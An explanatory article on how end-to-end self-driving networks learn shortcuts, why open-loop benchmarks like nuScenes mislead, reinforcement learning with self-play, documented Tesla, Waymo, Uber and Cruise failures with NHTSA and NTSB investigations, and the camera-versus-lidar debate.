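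De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can use or ignore each cue, then run it with different cues switched off to find out which ones matter. A few tens of trial runs were enough on the control problems. But the method needs the scene broken down into separate cues, and they tested it only on simple tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the narrower case where the misleading cue is the previous action, and its method needs no trial runs during training. That case matters for cars because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. A network can work out what that was from either past video or the car's speed, and Tesla's network receives both.

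Codevilla and colleagues trained a network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that the car sometimes stopped and wouldn't start again. The network learned from recordings of a program that had complete information about the simulated town. In those recordings, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary from one moment to the next, usually because it was at a red light. The network learned to link low speed with not accelerating, so once the car had stopped, it tended to stay stopped. The researchers call this the "inertia problem", and counted a run as a case if the network didn't use the accelerator for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

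More training data could make inertia worse. In an empty, unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, a network trained on 10 hours of driving finished 91% of its runs and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours, it finished 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Not every timeout was caused by inertia, but the share of failures that were also rose with the amount of data. All the recordings came from one town, so the extra 90 hours added many more examples of waiting at lights but few new scenes. In the new town with familiar weather, however, success rose from 66% to 72%.

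Their partial fix was to train the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This leads it to use visible reasons for going fast or slow, such as a bend or a traffic light, and to depend less on the speed reading. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the change raised the success rate on empty streets from 66% to 90%, but in regular traffic only from 54% to 56%. Chance in training also affected the results, since of two networks that differed only in their random seed, one ran into other vehicles more often and the other kept stopping for no good reason.

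These results are from 2019, for a network that processed one image at a time, shrunk to 200 by 88 pixels, so its failure rates can't be applied to a current car. The misleading correlation is still present in driving data, though, because cars at red lights still mostly stay where they are.

### Planning a path with the cameras blanked out

A shortcut also turned up in a standard test that researchers used for years to compare planners. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Its score is the average distance, in metres, between that path and the one the human driver took.

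*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that had no cameras, lidar or map. Its 21 input numbers described the car's recent path, speed and acceleration, plus a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against published figures of 0.37 for VAD and 1.03 for UniAD, two leading research planners that use cameras. The command gave the network some help, because the researchers followed common practice and derived it from where the human driver went over the next three seconds.

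Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, thought the car's recent path was an unfair hint, since a human had driven it. They removed it from the inputs and kept the car's speed, acceleration, heading and command. They added a second measure, the share of planned paths that hit the edge of the road. The versions of UniAD and VAD below receive the car's own motion as well as the camera images.

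| Planner | Cameras | Average error | Paths hitting the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Network with the car's motion and a command | No | 0.35 m | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the same speed | No | 0.83 m | 8.62% |

The planner without cameras ranks first when judged by distance alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, 73.9% of which is straight driving, where carrying on as before is usually right. The two planners with cameras rank ahead of it on the road-edge measure.

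A good score for a blind planner shows only that the test is too easy. Li and colleagues' next experiment is more worrying because it tested VAD, a planner that does have cameras. When they fed VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, yet its planned paths were hardly worse. When they instead set its speed input to 100 metres a second, the paths became absurd. VAD had learned to plan mainly from the car's own speed, which its good score on nuScenes did not reveal.

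### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The nuScenes comparison is an *open-loop test*, in which the network plans a path but never drives it. The next image is always the one the human driver saw, whatever the network planned. The test therefore can't detect compounding errors, and a network can score well by using shortcuts that only work when a human is driving. In a *closed-loop test*, the network drives on a road or in a simulator, and its actions change the images it receives next.

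The two kinds of test can rank networks in opposite orders. The clearest example is an older experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity, in the first row, measures how badly a network predicts the demonstrator's actions, so lower is better.

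| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back recordings (open-loop) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (closed-loop) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (closed-loop) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (closed-loop) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

An engineer choosing by the recordings would have picked the network that crashed nearly twice as often.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TerraTransfer++*, ran the released versions of UniAD and VAD through HUGSim, a closed-loop test with 436 scenarios. HUGSim rebuilds real recorded streets using Gaussian splatting, so it looks much more realistic than CARLA's invented towns. UniAD scored 0.244 and VAD 0.187 (higher is better). This reverses their order on nuScenes only if Xiong and colleagues ran the official version of VAD with the lower nuScenes error. Li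 and colleagues list two official versions, with errors of 0.37 and 0.72 metres, against 0.66 for the official UniAD.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, arguing that their speed helps researchers develop methods quickly and that the real problem is the choice of test scenes and measures. Li and colleagues' road-edge measure supports part of that argument, since it exposed a weakness that average distance had missed. But better scenes can't show what a network does after its own mistake. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, is a compromise that scores a four-second plan by criteria such as safety margins and staying on the road. Researchers call it "pseudo closed-loop" because the network still doesn't drive the car.

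Closed-loop tests also have problems, because a simulator has to generate both what the cameras would see and how other drivers would react, and it does neither perfectly. In HUGSim's "Extreme" scenarios, some of the other vehicles hit the car being tested whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues found that a car that accelerated straight ahead, ignoring everything, scored 0.227 in these scenarios, higher than the 0.162 scored by their own network, which waited for oncoming vehicles.

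### Learning from rewards

*Reinforcement learning*, which Tesla also uses, attacks compounding errors at the source by letting the network practise. If r₁ is the reward or penalty for the network's first step, r₂ for its second and so on, training maximises:

expected total reward = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

E is an average over drives that the network itself produces, so training includes the situations that follow its mistakes. A network that braked only when a dashboard light was on would hit pedestrians during training and lose reward for it.

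Somebody must then decide what to reward. If the only penalty were for collisions, the best policy would be to stay parked, so the car must also be rewarded for making progress. Xiong and colleagues add up terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, comfort, keeping to the lane, speed and obeying traffic rules, among others. Each term has a weight, as in Tesla's old hand-written planner. They draw new weights at random for every simulated car and give them to the network as input, so that it learns a range of driving styles.

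The network also needs to make mistakes during training, and recordings are poorly suited to this. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoIRL-AD*, tried to do it without a simulator. Their system proposes several paths for a recorded scene and predicts the results with a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next, given the past and an action. The reward is zero if the path hits something. Otherwise it depends on how close the path is to the human's, so training still involves a good deal of imitation. A step that ends a metre from the human's receives 0.37 of the full reward.

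The researchers kept imitation because training on reward alone was unstable and the world model's predictions for strange actions were unreliable. The world model had learned only from competent human driving, so it could predict good outcomes for bad actions. They therefore trained one planner by imitation and another by reward, compared the two at intervals, and copied parameters from the better one to the worse. The combined method's planned paths were closer to the human's and had a lower collision rate than those of the imitation method it was built on. But this was an open-loop test on nuScenes, so it does not show whether the network would recover from its own errors.

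Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at the automated-vehicle software company Applied Intuition, went further and copied no human driving. They note that collisions happen only about once in 16,000 hours of ordinary driving, so recordings contain few of them. This is less of a problem for Tesla, because at that rate the 4.4 million hours a day that Elluswamy estimates its customers drive would include about 275 collisions. But those would mostly show how people get into collisions, and the network may get into them in different ways.

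Their network first learns in a simulator that represents cars and lanes as lists of numbers, without images. One network controls every car, so each car practises in traffic with copies of itself (*self-play*). Each car starts at a random place on a real map with a goal 20 to 100 metres ahead, and chooses one of 12 actions every tenth of a second. In 96 hours on 16 graphics processors, the cars covered more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. The researchers estimate that drawing camera images at every step would have been about 6,000 times slower.

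This trained driver then becomes the teacher for a network with cameras. The researchers keep the part that chooses actions and replace the part that reads lists of cars and lanes with one that reads images. They train the new part on camera images paired with the matching lists, until the network chooses the same actions as the teacher. Most of the pairs come from about 51 hours of recorded driving.

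On HUGSim, the camera network scored 0.548, close to the 0.562 of its teacher, which has exact information about the scene. The best earlier system scored 0.428, and LTF, the best of the three imitation-trained planners in the comparison, scored 0.266. The lead is large, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and only in simulation. They had also trained their network on 300,000 images from the test scenes, covering about a tenth of the total route length. They report that self-play still beat imitation with equal data and computing power when they left these images out. If that result holds, the images can't explain the whole lead.

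The system trained "without demonstrations" still uses human data. It relies on maps and on labelled positions of vehicles in real images, and the goal it receives with each recorded image is the place where the human driver ended up. Cars that practise only with copies of themselves may also develop habits that people don't share. In a test of how closely simulated drivers resemble real ones, the teacher scored 0.632, about the same as the best systems that learn from human recordings. A reference based on recorded driving scores 0.722.

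The weakest results are for recovery. In the part of NAVSIM's hard test that puts the car off its normal course, a version of the camera network that plans whole paths scored 90.2 for staying on the drivable area, while a rival system, DriveZero-Scale, scored 95.6. Xiong and colleagues list recovery and safety margins as weaknesses that the camera network shares with its teacher. This is disappointing because the main benefit expected from self-play was practice at getting out of trouble.

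## Which road situations have defeated these systems?

On public roads, cars driven by these systems have run red lights, passed stopped school buses, entered closed freeway lanes and stopped in fast traffic. Teslas have also crashed in glare and fog and into parked emergency vehicles. The same mistake can have several causes. A car that runs a red light may have failed to detect the light (perception), wrongly predicted that crossing traffic would wait (prediction), or detected everything correctly and still chosen a bad path (planning). It may also have followed a faulty rule written by its engineers. Each cause needs a different repair, and video filmed from outside the car rarely shows which one was responsible.

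### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened its main investigation (PE25012) into whether FSD obeys traffic law on 7 October 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Of these reports, 44 were complaints to NHTSA, and the rest came from the media and from crash reports that companies must file.

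Many of the reports involve red lights. Eighteen complaints and one media report allege that FSD didn't stop fully, moved off before the light changed, or showed the wrong signal on the screen. In six of the crash reports, a Tesla entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely first, which suggests the software had detected the light, or at least some reason to wait. It may then have misread the signal or responded to a green light meant for another lane.

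Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so something about the place may have contributed, such as the position of the signals or an error in the map. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there. If the fix was specific to Joppa, it would not help at similar junctions elsewhere.

Another 22 reports describe cars entering opposing lanes, crossing double yellow lines or trying to turn into a road the wrong way. Eleven describe cars going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a lane meant for through traffic. Some reports appear in more than one group. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had time to catch FSD's errors, as they are supposed to. In some incidents the car apparently moved into an opposing lane with little warning.

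By 3 December the file had grown to 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). NHTSA wrote only that these 80 reports "may relate" to the alleged defect, so they can't be counted as established violations. The agency also included rail crossings in its definition of the defect, but did not say how many incidents occurred there.

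For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It was to show how the system had classified the signals and lane markings, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. In a modular system, this evidence would help considerably in locating the fault. It may help less with FSD, because its single network can output the correct colour of a light without having used that colour to drive.

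Tesla was slow to supply the evidence. In January it told the agency that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Most of the search results were unrelated to traffic violations. Tesla expected to prepare detailed answers for only ten confirmed incidents a week. Electrek (2026) reported a second extension in February, which moved the deadline for video and crash-recorder files to 9 March. NHTSA granted another in a memo of the same title dated 20 March. At that point PE25012 was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding since.

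In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on, but not whether it was FSD or the older Autopilot, according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). FSD is meant to stop at stop signs, so if it was on, it failed at something it was built to do. Basic Autopilot was never designed to respond to them, so if that was on, the software may have worked as intended while the driver expected too much of it.

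In a similar complaint, a petition that NHTSA received on 23 September 2026 alleges that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. School-zone limits are harder to follow than ordinary ones because they often apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 cars. The agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition, so these are still allegations.

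### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, drivers in both directions must usually stop and wait until it has finished loading or unloading. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a bus that was letting students off. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to the students and then the extended stop arm (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

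NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that one media report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought there had probably been other such incidents. By early December, the Austin school district had counted 19 incidents since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Nobody was hurt in Atlanta, and Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it had found.

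Waymo explained that fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has long included features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

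On this account, the car recognised the bus but made a prediction error, which became dangerous because the planner gave "don't block the bus" priority over "stay stopped". Neither part would necessarily have looked faulty by itself. The old feature had not caused this behaviour before August, and the new prediction method may well have been better in most traffic.

Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars that already had the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the company's cars better than human drivers in this respect.

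The violations continued. Waymo wrote to the Austin school district on 5 November to assure it that updates were in place, but the district counted five more violations after that date, according to a letter quoted by School Bus Fleet. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since the rollout took until 17 November. That can't explain an incident on 1 December, when a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 incidents and Atlanta nine by late January. Both districts asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused to halt its service in Austin.

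One of the later incidents had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

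The software had correctly stopped the car and sent a person the right question. Waymo's November fix changed how the car ranks two goals, so it could not have prevented that person's wrong answer. The design still contributed, because it let one mistaken reply override a correct stop. These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It later began looking into another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

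On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that most of the incidents found in the earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished the update. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

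Waymo answered that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026 (statement in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The weekly rate of incidents could have fallen even if most of them happened after the fix, because the fault ran for about two months before the fix and more than four months passed between the fix and the end of March. The lack of citations since then is encouraging, especially as the period includes the first months of a new school year. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and schools were on holiday for part of that time.

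### Why a patch can fail

Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall failed to fully address the issue. The Austin incident suggests one reason. Several different faults can make a car pass a school bus, and engineers who fix one may leave the others in place.

Rare failures are also hard to test for. If a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with school buses, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* encounters is:

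chance of a clean test = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate is one in 5,000 encounters, a company that tests its fix on 1,000 encounters has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, even if the fix did nothing. Peña said in January that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so a failure this rare would still happen nearly every week. Engineers can replay the known failures in simulation, but that mostly tests for the fault they already understand.

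Waymo could identify the fault and change the ranking, but a single end-to-end network may have no such ranking to change. Tesla's engineers would have to add examples or adjust the rewards and retrain, which can alter parameters that also affect other manoeuvres. A modular system can have a similar problem, since a change to Waymo's prediction triggered the bad behaviour around buses.

Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks in 2026. On 11 and 19 April, six of them in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made improvements. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.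 So Waymo did not attribute the events to perception or planning alone, even though it has all the recordings.

Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one day, which also illustrates a risk that human drivers rarely pose. People misjudge roadworks for their own reasons, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so one unfamiliar layout can defeat them all. A good update can also improve the whole fleet. Waymo sent out new software in June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

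The fault was easier to locate when a Waymo met floodwater, because the car perceived the hazard but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, the empty car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain without changing the driving software, keeping cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. That can work quickly if the company can predict where the water will be.

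### Pedestrians where the software did not expect them

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. On the night of 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing, when an Uber test car hit her at about 39 mph. The car's safety driver had been looking at a phone. The NTSB obtained Uber's data and published an unusually complete reconstruction of the crash in 2019.

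The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated an "other" object as stationary and expected a vehicle or bicycle to keep to its lane. So it repeatedly predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, although she was walking steadily towards it.

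Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency braking by one second so that the car wouldn't brake for false alarms. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. Perception, prediction and a deliberate rule all failed, and the records show how each contributed. The NTSB nevertheless named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety practices as a contributing factor.

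Better object recognition would have helped, and so would a predictor that kept an object's history even when its label was uncertain. Tesla's occupancy network addresses part of this problem because it doesn't need to identify objects, but the software must still predict where they will go.

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco failed to respond safely after hitting someone. A human driver had struck a woman and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which was run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her before it stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

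Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent later examined the data for Cruise and found that the car had wrongly registered the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible when the crash is minor, but in this case the movement injured the woman a second time. Her legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. An attentive human driver would have known that there had been a serious collision and would have got out to look.

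Cruise's first public statements about the collision left out the dragging, and the public learned the cause only because regulators pressed for the evidence. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and it ended its robotaxi business in 2024.

### A city without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut across a large part of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and many Waymos stopped in the streets, some in junctions. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

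Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop. They had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm what it had detected before going on. Waymo had kept this precaution from its early days. With so many signals out at once, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

Requests can pile up quickly. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive, 500 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them must wait another five. Although each car is behaving cautiously, together they block the streets that fire engines need.

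According to Waymo, the cars detected the dark signals and had the right driving rule, but a second rule, about when to ask for help, failed. That rule had worked as long as cars got into difficulty one at a time. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. That makes sense for blackouts, although the wrong answer in Austin three weeks later shows that a check can fail when the person carrying it out makes a mistake. Outsiders could see the stalled cars, but only Waymo has the records behind its explanation.

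### Teslas that stopped in fast traffic

In October 2025, two drivers died after their Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance on. Both cars were 2020 Model 3s. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, summarises the cases, which Electrek had matched to Tesla's reports to NHTSA:

- On 6 October, at about 9.25 pm, a car stood in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry.
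- On 31 October, just after 3 am, a car stood on Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford pickup hit it from behind.

Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver assistance system was engaged and that each car was at 0 mph. It blacked out the crash descriptions, software versions and operating area fields, calling them confidential business information.

The remaining evidence fits several explanations. The network may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception error. A fault may have shut down part of the system. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car may have stopped because nobody responded to its warnings. In that case the software would have worked as Tesla designed it, and the mistake would be the rule that made the car stop in its lane when it might have been able to reach the shoulder. The reports do not establish whether the system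 was FSD or Autopilot. Tesla could probably rule out some of these explanations from its own data.

### Rare events handled well

Tesla and Waymo can both point to unusual situations that their cars handled well. Tesla has a clip of a car braking early for another vehicle that was spinning towards a barrier. Waymo cites a collision on 23 January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries.

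Waymo said in a statement, reported by Blad, that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. Waymo estimates from a model that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 6 mph it has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. If the figures are right, the perception and braking were very good.

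However, Waymo's comparison starts with both drivers doing 17 mph, so it doesn't test whether that speed was too fast for the conditions. NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful person might have slowed down before any child appeared. NHTSA's investigation of the crash therefore includes how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at such times.

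Another weakness of success videos is that companies choose them. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 hazards such as spinning cars and children running into the road. The company would have 900 good clips if the fleet handled 90% of them well and 500 if it handled half, and viewers of the best ten could not tell the difference. Complaint files and school bus cameras have the opposite bias, because they mainly collect failures. To learn how often a system copes with a given situation, a researcher needs to count every encounter, good and bad. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark signals is part of such a count, but the number of cars that got stuck at them is missing.

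## Can the car tell when it cannot see?

Sun glare, fog and dust can hide the road from a camera, but a driving network produces a steering command for any image, even one that doesn't show the road. Tesla's cars therefore also run *degradation detection*, software that checks whether the cameras' view is clear enough and warns the driver if it isn't. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which FSD gave this warning too late or not at all. The investigation has reopened an old dispute about whether cameras are enough or cars also need radar and lidar, which fail in different conditions.

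### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

A camera measures how much light of each colour reaches it from each direction. As Miller explains, it is a passive sensor, which depends on light from elsewhere. Lidar and radar are active sensors, which send out a signal and pick up the reflection. The time *t* that the signal takes to return gives the distance directly:

distance = speed of light × t / 2

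For a car 50 metres ahead, *t* is about a third of a microsecond. Lidar fires laser pulses in many directions, and the reflections form a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching, because the approach raises the frequency of the reflected wave. But ordinary car radar locates reflections imprecisely, so a stopped car can be hard to distinguish from a metal sign above the lane.

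| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | Can lose all detail near the sun | Works, with some added noise | Works normally |
| Darkness | Records only what lamps light up | Works normally | Works normally |
| Fog or dust | Contrast fades with distance | Range falls, sometimes sharply | Mostly works |
| Rain | Drops on the glass blur the image | Drops and spray cause false reflections | Mostly works, with less range in heavy rain |
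| Colour of a traffic light | Yes | No | No |

Fog affects the sensors differently because of the size of its droplets, which are typically about a hundredth of a millimetre across. That is much larger than the wavelength of light, so the droplets scatter light in all directions. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, and most of its signal passes through. For a camera, the contrast left at distance *d* is roughly:

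remaining contrast = e^(−3d/V)

Visibility in fog is the distance at which contrast falls to about 5%. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22% of its contrast. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only about 5% as much light returns from that car as would in clear air. Lidar therefore helps little in thick fog, though it works well in glare and darkness. Miller reports that in the American military's 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, radar could still detect metal obstacles when dust from a vehicle in front hid the road from the cameras and lidar.

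### Distance from flat images

A camera doesn't measure distance, so the software has to work it out. One cue is size. If a car has a true width W and is Z metres away, its width in the image, *w*, is:

w = f × W / Z

The value of *f* depends on the lens. If *f* is 2,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide is 36 pixels wide at 100 metres and 72 at 50. A one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by almost 3 metres when the car is 100 metres away but by only 0.7 metres when it is 50 metres away, so halving the distance makes the estimate about four times as precise.

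Another cue is movement. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) towards that car, which has stopped 100 metres ahead. Half a second later the Tesla is 15 metres closer and the image has grown from 36 pixels to 42.35. The growth gives the remaining distance, even if the software doesn't know how wide the car is:

Z = 15 × 36 / (42.35 − 36) = 85 metres

At 36 frames a second, however, the image grows by only 0.3 pixels from one frame to the next. This is hard to measure, so the software needs several frames. Miller says this made Dickmanns' camera-only Mercedes of the 1990s unsafe when another car suddenly cut in.

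Modern networks do much better because they combine size, movement, the object's position on the road and the overlap between cameras. They have also learned what these cues usually mean from huge numbers of clips. But every cue depends on finding the object in the image, and fog or glare may hide its edges. Lidar and radar can measure the distance to an object without recognising it.

### The dispute over sensors

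Tesla began removing the forward radar from its new cars in 2021, and an update turned it off in older ones. The company has given several reasons for relying on cameras.

The simplest reason for Tesla to leave out lidar is cost. By Miller's estimates, a Waymo in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. The gap has probably narrowed as lidar has become cheaper, but leaving it out still saves money and means one less part that can break.

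Karpathy argued in 2019 that people drive with their eyes and a brain, on roads with signs and signals designed for eyes. This is a good argument that cameras can supply enough information in most conditions, but it doesn't show that Tesla's cameras are as good as eyes. Miller notes that human eyes have separate cells for low light. People also squint, lower the sun visor and slow down when they can't see well. A robotaxi company may also want a car that does better than a person in fog.

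Musk's more technical reason is that radar adds noise. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar made the overall signal worse. As an invented example of how that could happen, suppose that in glare the cameras miss 30% of hazards and the radar misses 10%, independently of each other, but the radar raises nine times as many false alarms as the cameras.

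- If the car brakes when *either* sensor reports a hazard, it misses only 3% of hazards, but it brakes for ten times as many false alarms as with cameras alone.
- If it brakes only when *both* do, it has few false alarms but misses 37% of hazards, more than with cameras alone.

So an extra sensor can make a car drive worse if engineers combine the signals badly. A network trained on both signals could in principle learn when to rely on each, and ignore the radar if it never helped. But extra inputs can still worsen its driving, as the car's past positions did in the Grand Theft Auto experiment that de Haan and colleagues reprinted.

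Tesla's cars still braked falsely after the company removed the radar. Complaints began to climb in November 2021, and NHTSA opened an investigation into the problem in February 2022, according to The Brake Report. The agency has since closed the investigation. The timing is some evidence that radar was not the main cause of false braking, but it doesn't show how many complaints there would have been with radar.

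Musk has also conceded, in private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he objected that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and reports that Musk did not respond to that point. High-resolution radar is better at distinguishing a stopped car from a sign, which was a problem with older radar.

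Miller's evidence against relying on cameras alone includes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white trailers crossing the road. The NTSB found that the vision systems had failed to detect the trailers against a bright sky. But Teslas still had forward radar in those years, so the crashes also suggest that a basic radar may not help. A crossing trailer moves across the car's path rather than along it, so its radar return can resemble that of a fixed object. Software that ignores fixed objects to avoid braking for signs may therefore ignore the trailer too.

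The dispute over lidar lacks a fair measurement. Waymo's and Tesla's fleets differ in their maps, software and operating areas as well as their sensors, so comparing their crash rates can't isolate the effect of lidar. A better test would run the same driving system with and without each sensor in the same fog and glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for part of this evidence, namely the greatest distance at which its sensors detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Tesla does not appear to have published those distances.

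### NHTSA's visibility investigation

NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. Tesla's general position is that the system cannot drive itself, as ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* noted.

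On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The case then covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and by NHTSA's count 3,203,754 cars. The alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to react properly to poor visibility, is now the failure of the degradation detection system to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

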